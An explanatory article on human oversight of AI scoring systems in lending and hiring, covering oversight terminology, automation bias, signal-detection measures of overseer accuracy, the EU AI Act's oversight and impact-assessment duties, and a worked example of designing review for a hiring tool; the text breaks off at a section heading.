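# Human oversight of AI systems: how it is organised, who takes part, and whether diverse overseers find more harms

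## What human oversight of AI is and who can take part

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it and have the power to question, correct or stop it. Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use AI to score, rank and sort people, and EU law will require human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The provider is the company that develops and markets such a system. A bank that uses the system to score loan applications is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected people. An overseer is someone an organisation assigns to monitor the system or review its outputs while it is in use.

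In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state of Massachusetts (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest had failed to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the lender used a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early. The National Law Review reported that regulators also alleged a lack of appropriate oversight in the lender's override processes, through which people replace or reverse a system's output.

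Suppose a rule of this kind wrongly rejects an applicant. Several people might notice something wrong, but each would notice something different. The applicant knows her own finances but doesn't see anyone else's result. A loan officer sees many files, though perhaps not those the rule removed at the first stage. An analyst with a year of decisions could compare refusal rates between groups and still not know that this applicant's income looked odd because she had changed jobs. A tester could have run invented applicants through the model before the lender used it. Someone in management decided that knockout rules were acceptable in the first place.

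### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for human oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, add the term "human in command". *Human oversight of AI systems*, on the legal website In Principle, explains this as supervising the system at a high level and deciding when and how to use it. Some authors prefer "over the loop", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

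People use these labels loosely. The guidelines' definition of a human in the loop, repeated in the online guide *Human Agency and Oversight*, requires only the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. A manager who could overrule a hiring recommendation, but doesn't have to do anything for it to take effect, would fit both that definition and "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test instead in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Suppose a loan officer stays home for a week. If no refusal letters go out until she returns, she is in the loop, a "gate" whose approval each decision requires. If the letters go out anyway, she is on the loop, a "switch" that can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. Which one she is can depend on a detail of the software, such as whether it waits for her approval or acts unless she objects within thirty seconds.

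Requiring a person to approve each decision may protect nobody. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file without judging any of them is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this a "veneer" of human oversight. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is always on the loop, and must also be prepared for the task and in a position to reduce the system's risks substantially. A loan officer can both approve each file and watch for faults in the system, but she is then checking a process she takes part in. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person at another level to review patterns across many decisions.

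The test depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, as Baum and Laux accept. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line, or the line and the inspector as a single system with a human in the loop. Credit scoring raises the same boundary question. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so the clerk who reads the score may not be the first decision-maker in the chain.

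### Four points at which people oversee

Authors also disagree about how much of this counts as oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on real-time review because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood call real-time intervention "control" and use "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. Together, these accounts cover four points in a system's life: testing before release, review during use, audit afterwards, and the decision whether to use the system at all.

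Before release, a group of testers called a red team tries to make the system misbehave, to find faults before they cause harm. The provider's developers and hired specialists usually do this work, but applicants with foreign credit histories and staff who handle complaints could do it too. The European Commission's guidelines call for involving stakeholders throughout a system's life cycle. When the red team finds a fault, someone must still repair or restrict the system to prevent harm.

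During use, the reviewer is normally a professional. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or judge the same case without seeing it. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that one group at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany discussed parents as overseers of AI that their children use. A loan applicant can also take part if the lender lets her contest a refusal before it becomes final. Review during use need not be fast. If a lender has each week's refusals checked on Friday before posting the letters, the reviewer can still stop each one, so Baum and Laux class such a check with live monitoring.

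After the decision letters have gone out, internal auditors, outside firms, compliance officers and engineers audit the records in bulk. They can find patterns that no single file shows, such as a gap in refusal rates between groups, but their corrections mostly help later applicants. Audits also tend to cover only a sample of records. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example. At that rate, a lender that refused 40 people from one small immigrant community would expect to examine four of their files.

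Users can fill part of that gap. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described "everyday oversight", in which users investigate and document algorithmic failures themselves and often find harms that formal audits miss. The published summary of the talk supports the claim that users find different harms, but it gives no counts.

A person or group also decides whether to use a system, for what purpose, and when to withdraw it. In a company this is usually management. In a hospital it might be a radiology committee like the one described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which limits an AI tool to certain patient groups. Elected councils, workers' representatives and panels of affected people could share the decision, and the EDPS recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. Taking part in such a body does not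 always give people power over the decision. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### How overseers go wrong, and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there are signs that it is wrong. A loan officer with this bias might see payslips that contradict the income figure on the screen and still follow the system's advice to refuse the loan. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An officer might ignore the system's fraud warnings after it gives one wrong score, although the warnings are right more often than she is. The survey *AI,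 Meet Human* (2024) treats both over-reliance and aversion as well documented. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) reports that research on human oversight as a whole has produced mixed results, and derives conditions under which oversight can be effective.

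How often people agree with a machine does not show whether they are making an error, or which one. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Whether that rate is worrying depends on how often the system is right.

Two other quantities are more informative. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that overseers notice: an officer who catches 15 of 20 wrongful refusals has a detection rate of 75%. A false alarm is an acceptable output that an overseer flags as harmful, such as a sound refusal that the officer sends back. Both ideas come from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Take two invented officers who each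 review 200 refusals, 20 of them wrongful:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals flagged, of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Detection rate (H) | 75% | 90% |
| Sound refusals flagged, of 180 | 18 | 72 |
| False-alarm rate (FA) | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.30 | −0.51 |

Officer B catches more wrongful refusals, but does so by objecting to far more of everything. Sensitivity captures how well a person separates bad outputs from good ones:

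$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion captures readiness to object, and a negative value means a lean towards objecting:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies these formulas to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, and points out that scoring only detections rewards people for being suspicious. A lender might still prefer Officer B if missing a wrongful refusal is much worse than taking a needless second look. But a panel that flags more outputs than another is not necessarily better at recognising harm, and may only be quicker to object.

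Both rates can also be calculated only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong. X-ray security screening handles this with software that inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and records which ones the screener catches. A lender could plant faulty refusals in the same way, but unfairness is harder to plant. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring tool that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under a threshold set by the provider. But with ten candidates of each sex, three women and four men get interviews, a difference of one person. The overseer or her supervisor will often have to decide whether that is unfair, and two conscientious people can decide differently.

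### What "diverse" means, and why anyone wants it

Who the overseers are matters more when the answer depends on judgment. Calls for diverse oversight can mean at least four things. A lender, for example, could choose reviewers who differ in ethnicity, sex or age. It could choose people with lived experience, such as applicants a bank has turned down. It could mix professions, such as credit analysts, software engineers and discrimination lawyers. Or it could choose people who disagree about what makes a refusal fair. These kinds of diversity overlap, but four credit analysts of different ethnicities may still have the same training, view of risk and clean credit history.

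The reasons to expect a benefit also differ. On demographic group, *AI, Meet Human* says only that overseers' traits probably play a role in their decisions, which leaves open whether the decisions improve. The case for mixing professions rests partly on practical experience. Gaube and colleagues tried out a planning template for oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that thorough answers needed people with domain, technical and governance expertise. They did not measure whether mixed teams detect more errors. On lived experience, the EDPS argues that affected people such as loan applicants have insights that developers and auditors often lack. This is plausible for the applicant who changed jobs, but the EDPS does not support it with measurements.

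There are three reasons to involve a wider range of people in oversight. The first is to find more harms. The second is fairness, because people affected by a system may have a claim to be heard even if they spot nothing new. The third is legitimacy, which means that the public has good grounds to accept a decision because of who made it and how.

Each reason for using diverse panels needs its own evidence. To show that they find more harms, a researcher would give the same outputs to a diverse panel and a uniform one of equal size, then compare their detection rates and false alarms. A survey in which applicants report more trust in a lender with a diverse panel could not replace that experiment, because trust can rise while wrongful refusals continue. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. If the experiment found no difference in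 detection, non-citizen applicants would still have a claim to a say over a rule that falls hardest on them. A closed committee of experts might give them no say even if it caught every wrongful refusal. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, supports collective decisions because they can reduce individual bias and make evaluation more balanced and transparent, though they do not guarantee greater competence.

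## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require many organisations to appoint human overseers for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that must pass an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting CVs for recruitment, scoring exams and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Overseers must have competence, training, authority and support. The Act contains no rule about their sex, ethnic origin, profession or personal experience of being scored by a machine.

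### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 is mainly about design, so its requirements apply to the provider. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Because fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, an overseer's job can include looking for gaps in refusal rates between groups as well as mistakes in individual files.

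Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build a measure into the product, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a credit-scoring program might hold every refusal letter until someone has opened the applicant's file. Alternatively, the provider could instruct the lender to have a second officer check a sample of refusals each week.

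Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
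- interpret the output correctly, using whatever explanation tools exist;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The article lists five abilities but sets no standard for results, such as a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms. An overseer could therefore have all five and still miss most wrongful refusals. The article mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, algorithm aversion.

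Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to resist it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, treats this as the failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The figure suggests that medical expertise gives limited protection, but a provider can't tell from it whether an on-screen warning would have helped.

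Paragraphs 1 to 4 also leave open whether anyone must approve each output. Under Baum and Laux's test, a person who can override or stop a system is a "switch", and the process can run without her. A lender could therefore let its software send refusals automatically while an officer monitors it, if this oversight suits the level of risk. Article 14(5) is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

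### Article 26: the people whom the deployer appoints

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A natural person is a human being, so a deployer can't meet this duty by having one AI system watch another.

The article does not define competence, training, authority or support. On an ordinary reading, a loan officer is competent if she can judge a credit file and knows what the score measures. Training teaches her how this particular system tends to fail. She has authority if her decision to reopen a refusal takes effect, and support if she has the time, information and backing to make that decision. An officer who must clear sixty files an hour has little time to consider overriding the system, even if she is allowed to.

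Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Within the provider's instructions, a deployer such as a bank decides how many overseers to appoint, which department they belong to and whether they work alone. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists other duties that make oversight possible. Deployers must make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which gives auditors records to compare. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

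An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them at the workplace. The Act does not require the employer to consult them or obtain their consent, though national law may. The duty to inform covers workers who are "subject to" the system, such as warehouse staff whose performance a program scores. It probably does not cover a loan officer who uses a program to score customers.

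Deployers must also tell customers and other people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This does not give those people a part in overseeing the system. The right to have a human review certain automated decisions comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate law.

### How a bank and its supplier divide the work

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system and uses it on people who apply for personal loans. The supplier, as provider, and the bank, as deployer, then divide the work:

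| Task | Provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a score | Describes the system's limits and supplies tools for interpreting its output | Appoints people who can judge a credit file and trains them on the system |
| Resisting automation bias | Designs the system so that reviewers can stay aware of the risk | Gives reviewers the training and time to check |
| Overriding a score | Makes it possible to disregard or reverse the output | Gives reviewers the authority to do so |
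| Stopping the system | Supplies a safe way to halt it | Decides who may halt it, and suspends use if it sees a risk |
| Protecting applicants | Supplies information about risks | Tells applicants about the system and assesses its effects on their rights before first use |

In the case of the applicant whose income looked odd because she had changed jobs, the provider has probably failed in its design duty if the screen shows only the word "refuse" and the officer can neither see why nor change the result. If the software allows overrides but the bank counts each one against the officer's bonus, the bank has given the officer authority in name only and withheld support. The case is harder if the instructions recommend reviewing only scores near the cut-off and this applicant's score is far below it. The bank may then follow the instructions exactly without anyone opening her file. The fault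 in that case lies in the choice of oversight measure, which the provider made and the bank accepted.

A financial institution fulfils the duty to monitor the system's operation by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. It must still appoint competent overseers under Article 26(2).

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This happens if the bank puts its own name on the scoring system, modifies it substantially, or turns a general-purpose AI system that nobody had classed as high-risk into a tool for scoring borrowers. The bank's own developers would then have to meet Article 14.

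### Who has a say

Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to involving affected people. It requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Our bank must therefore carry out an assessment, but a private manufacturer that buys a hiring tool does not have to, even though that tool is also high-risk.

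According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the bank must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer, describe how human oversight will work, and plan what to do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

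So the bank has to consider non-citizen applicants if its model is likely to affect them, but the article doesn't require it to consult any. Consultation appears only in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page states that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", particularly in the public sector.

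Others have tried to build more participation into the assessment. Two organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, published a guide to carrying it out in December 2025. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the guide includes potentially affected people, or suitable proxies for them, in deliberations about how severe and likely the harms are. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article about public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard and that national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny. On that view, a country could make consultation compulsory for its welfare offices. It would have much less room to add to providers' duties, which the article describes as fully harmonised across the EU.

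The Act mentions diversity elsewhere, in Article 95(2), which tells the Commission's AI Office and the member states to facilitate voluntary codes of conduct. The suggested contents, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95* page, cover inclusive and diverse development teams, stakeholder participation in design, and the prevention of harm to vulnerable people and to gender equality. Recital 165, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter X* page, also mentions gender balance in development teams. Organisations can apply the codes to high-risk systems as well as others.

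Both provisions concern the people who build a system. Recital 27 comes closest to addressing the people who oversee it. It repeats seven principles from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and describes them as non-binding. One principle calls for developing and using AI systems in a way that includes diverse actors, and "use" could cover oversight. The list in Article 95(2) is open-ended, so a voluntary code could also include a commitment to recruit diverse overseers.

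The EU AI Act does not require overseers to be diverse, and any encouragement of diversity among them has to be inferred from a general principle in a recital. The Act expressly encourages diverse developers and, more weakly, consultation of affected groups.

Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence. If a bank receives many applications from people with foreign credit histories, an overseer who can't interpret those histories arguably lacks that competence, and the bank might have to train her or add someone who can. An officer of any origin could meet this requirement, though, because it concerns knowledge. Even Article 14(5), which requires two reviewers with competence, training and authority, doesn't require them to differ from each other.

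### Whether competence is enough

There are good reasons to require only competence. A loan officer who cannot read a credit file will miss wrongful refusals whatever her background. Organisations can train staff to be competent, but a small lender with two loan officers cannot assemble a panel that resembles its applicants. Selecting staff by ethnic origin or religion could also breach EU employment discrimination law, which permits positive action only within limits. Legislators who wanted to require diverse overseers on the grounds that they find more harms would need evidence of that effect across uses as different as exam scoring and credit.

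One weakness of the rule is that competence is hard to verify. Regulators can check that a bank assigned an overseer and held a training course, as Bauer observes, but neither is good evidence that the overseer could catch a bad output. Without some test of performance, a competence requirement may amount to little more than requiring a training certificate.

The rule also applies to each overseer separately, which is a problem when colleagues make mistakes on the same cases. If two officers each catch 75% of wrongful refusals and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch about 94%. If they miss the same files, perhaps because they learned the same rule of thumb about applicants who change jobs, together they still catch only 75%. Both pairs could satisfy Article 26. A mix of training or experience might move a team towards the higher figure, but hiring two people of different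 ethnicity doesn't guarantee it.

Requiring overseers to be competent also does little for fairness, because it gives rejected applicants no hearing. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine whether Article 27 protects people adequately when vulnerability and overlapping identities are taken into account. They treat the Act's 23 fundamental rights as an incomplete guide to what AI can affect.

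The two objections call for different remedies. A bank worried about missed harms can plant known errors among its files, see which ones its team overlooks, and recruit or train people who notice them. Article 26(3) leaves it free to do this, and the results would be better evidence of competence than a certificate. If applicants should be consulted as a matter of fairness, the law would need to require it, since a bank can currently leave it out. Article 27 would be the natural place for this duty because it already requires the bank to name the groups at risk.

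### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of these obligations through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring and hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, the obligations were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which would have raised the cost of compliance.

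The postponement did not change Articles 14 and 26, but it did allow exceptions for products. Where existing product law protects people at least as well, the Commission may limit specific requirements in a range of articles that includes Article 14. It must adopt the rules for this by 2 August 2027. Machinery moves out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission is to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, which are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

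Older systems may remain exempt for much longer, because the rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as substantial modification. The test concerns the type and model, so a single unit lawfully sold before the deadline can exempt later copies. Our bank could install an unchanged scoring model in 2029 and, if the supplier had first sold it in 2026, remain outside Articles 14 and 26. The practical reach of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders often retrain their models on new data, and someone will have to decide whether that alters the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

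One duty that affects overseers already applies. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, to take measures on "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Originally, the measures had to ensure, as far as organisations could, that their staff had sufficient literacy. Since 27 July 2026, the measures have had "to support the development of" literacy, and the new text adds that organisations need not guarantee any individual's level. The measures must still take account of the people on whom the organisation will use the system, so a lender's training should reflect who its applicants are.

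The amendment gives the Commission and the member states a duty to support organisations. The organisations keep a more softly worded duty of their own, although Cooley, a law firm, summarises the amendment as a shift to the duty on public bodies. The softer wording doesn't lower the standard in Article 26, under which overseers of high-risk systems must have the "necessary" competence and training. Until December 2027, though, a bank with a credit-scoring system faces only the softer duty under the Act.

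### Draft guidelines and nominal reviewers

A company can avoid the oversight rules if its system is not classed as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process and describe the software as an assistant.

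Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Bauer, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output. A system may remain high-risk even if the reviewer does have that power. This makes little practical difference for credit scoring, because the exemption from the high-risk class never covers systems that profile individuals. It matters more for tools that sort documents or prepare files without evaluating anyone.

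IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that the guidelines were due in February 2026. The European Commission published a draft on 19 May, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expected a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines will cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of such systems must do, and the 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the articles that these must cover. These separate guidelines may clarify for banks what "necessary competence" means.

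### Who writes the standards

Technical standards will supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, one standard had appeared by then, on quality management. The others, including a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still in development.

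JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. In January 2026 the quality management draft failed to win enough support at its public enquiry, which produced 1,288 comments, and the committee had to revise it. Outsiders have trouble following the work because confidentiality rules cover ongoing projects. The committee has set up a group on inclusiveness, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs the group's newsletter, which encourages wider participation.

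In spring 2025 the committee surveyed its own members and observers about who takes part and how. It received 146 responses from 195 eligible people, a rate of 75%. ETUC reports that the results showed strengths, gaps and opportunities for more equitable participation, but its summary gives no figures for particular groups. It also warns that the responses may not be representative. For example, if 44 respondents came from civil society (an invented figure), the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 23% to 48%, depending on who the 49 people who didn't answer were. A head count also wouldn't show who has influence, because it would count a trade union delegate who attends one meeting the same as a company engineer who drafts a chapter.

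## Designing oversight for a hiring tool, step by step

Until the committee finishes its standards, employers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight involves. This section uses the example of an invented supermarket chain in the EU that receives 10,000 job applications a month, half from men and half from women. Applicants send a CV and record answers to a few questions. Software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the chain shortlists the 3,600 who reach the cut-off. The EU AI Act classes this use as high-risk. It treats the software company as the provider and the chain as the deployer.

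In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system's output or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the case, the system and her options to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which takes attention and rest as well as freedom.
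- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If she also has fitting intentions, she is effective too. All four conditions come in degrees, and the account does not specify how much of each is enough. The EDPS adopts the list in its 2025 guidance but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning the ability to override the system when appropriate. An exhausted reviewer could have permission to override the system and still lack self-control in the original sense.

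### List the harms

Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring tool much like this one. Its known weakness is that poor sound leads to bad transcripts, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and bad transcripts can lower their scores. The chain puts this harm at the top of its list and notes where each harm would become visible:

| Harm | Where someone could see it |
|---|---|
| A bad transcript lowers an applicant's score | In her file, if the reviewer plays the recording |
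| The software undervalues an unusual career | In the file, to someone who knows the job |
| The software shortlists women less often than men | In the monthly totals |
| Reviewers overrule sound outputs or favour one group | In a comparison of results before and after review |

Some tools are too flawed for oversight to fix. The EDPS argues that organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. If the supplier offered to score applicants' facial expressions, the chain should refuse the feature rather than appoint someone to oversee it.

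### Choose where people intervene

One safeguard is to have a person read every file before the chain sends a decision. At 5 minutes a file, this would take about 833 hours a month, or six people reading for 140 hours each. At one minute a file it would take 167 hours, but nobody can check a recording against its transcript in a minute.

Full review could also make the results worse. Suppose 2% of the outputs are wrong, which is 200 a month. If reviewers correct half of those but wrongly override 5% of the other 9,800, they miss 100 errors and add 490. That leaves 590 wrong results a month, compared with 200 from the software alone.

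These reviewers aren't especially bad. Their sensitivity (d′) is 1.64, which lies between those of the two loan officers compared earlier, and they are reluctant to object. But sound outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides produces a large number of them. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the detection rate and *FA* the share of sound outputs that reviewers override, review reduces the number of errors only when

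$$\frac{FA}{H} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *p* is 2% and *H* is 50%, *FA* would have to stay below about 1%. Alternatively, the chain could give the same reviewers only files in which more than about 9% of the outputs are wrong.

Alerts can help to find such files. In the case that Gaube and colleagues describe, a warning tool measures sound quality and transcription errors. Suppose the chain's version flags 1,000 files, of which 120 have wrong outputs. The same reviewers would correct 60 and spoil 44. That is a small gain, and it depends on the alerts working. No alert exists for a harm that nobody foresaw, so the chain adds a random sample of other rejections and lets any rejected applicant ask for a review:

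| Why a person reads the file | Files a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about sound or transcription | 1,000 | 5 | 83 |
| Random sample of other rejections | 300 | 5 | 25 |
| Applicant asks for a review | 128 | 15 | 32 |
| Total | 1,428 | | 140 |

The alerts miss 80 wrong outputs among the other 9,000 files. At that rate, the random sample would contain about three wrongful rejections, and reviewers would notice one or two. Reviewing the sample therefore corrects very few rejections, but it can reveal a kind of error that no alert covers yet.

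This calculation weights all errors equally, which the chain may not accept. An unnecessary interview takes about an hour, while a wrongful rejection may deprive someone of a job. Suppose reviewers read all 6,400 rejections and can add people to the shortlist but not remove them. At the same error rates, they would add 64 applicants who deserved an interview and about 314 who didn't. A chain that has the staff time for 533 hours of reading and 314 extra interviews might reasonably choose this.

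Official advice differs on whether alerts and samples are enough. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. The EDPS accepts sampling where full review is impractical, but warns that reviewers may find harm only after it has happened and that people outside the sample may have no immediate redress.

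The chain can solve the timing problem by holding rejection letters for a week while reviewers work through the sample. Rejected applicants outside the sample still get no human review, and their rejections could count as solely automated decisions, which the GDPR allows only in limited circumstances. AESIA's approach has a person decide every application, which may matter for fairness even if it adds errors. An employer that follows it needs reviewers with a rate of mistaken overrides well below 5%, or a rule that reviewers may only overturn rejections.

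### Monitor the totals as well as the files

Suppose the software shortlists 2,000 of the 5,000 men (40%) and 1,600 of the 5,000 women (32%). At the men's rate, another 400 women would have been shortlisted. A reviewer opens the file of one rejected woman, who scored 58 when the cut-off was 60. Her rejection isn't unusual, since most men missed the cut-off too, and either 58 or 61 might be a defensible score for her answers. The reviewer can't tell from the file whether she is one of the 400.

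Reading more files helps only a little. In a long day a reviewer might read 100 files picked at random, half of them from women. On average, 20 of the men and 16 of the women would be on the shortlist, but chance typically shifts that gap of four by about five in either direction. On nearly one day in four, she would see at least as many shortlisted women as men.

An analyst can find the gap without opening a file. It is 8 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

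$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{5000} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{5000}} \approx 0.0096$$

or about one percentage point. The gap is more than eight times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Smaller groups need more patience. For a group with 100 applicants a month, the margin of error on an 8-point gap is about 9 points after one month and under 5 after four. The analyst also needs to know who belongs to each group. Many application forms ask for sex, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin.

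The gap between men's and women's overall shortlisting rates may come from the jobs they apply for. Suppose the software shortlists 50% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 25% for office jobs, with no difference between men and women in either. If 60% of the men but only 28% of the women apply for warehouse jobs, the overall rates are 40% for men and 32% for women. The analyst has to compare men and women who applied for the same job. If a gap remains, reading more rejected files won't fix it, and someone must examine what leads the software to shortlist an applicant.

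Equal rates wouldn't prove that the tool works, either. The software could garble one recording in ten and still shortlist 36% of each sex, and only someone who played the recordings would notice.

Researchers disagree about whether the analyst's work is oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. They include group fairness among the things to monitor over days or weeks. Sterz and colleagues do not count monitoring a system's performance as human oversight, though an overseer may also do it. The dispute is partly about words, but an employer that based its job descriptions on the narrower definition could hire six reviewers and never calculate the two rates.

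### Assign people

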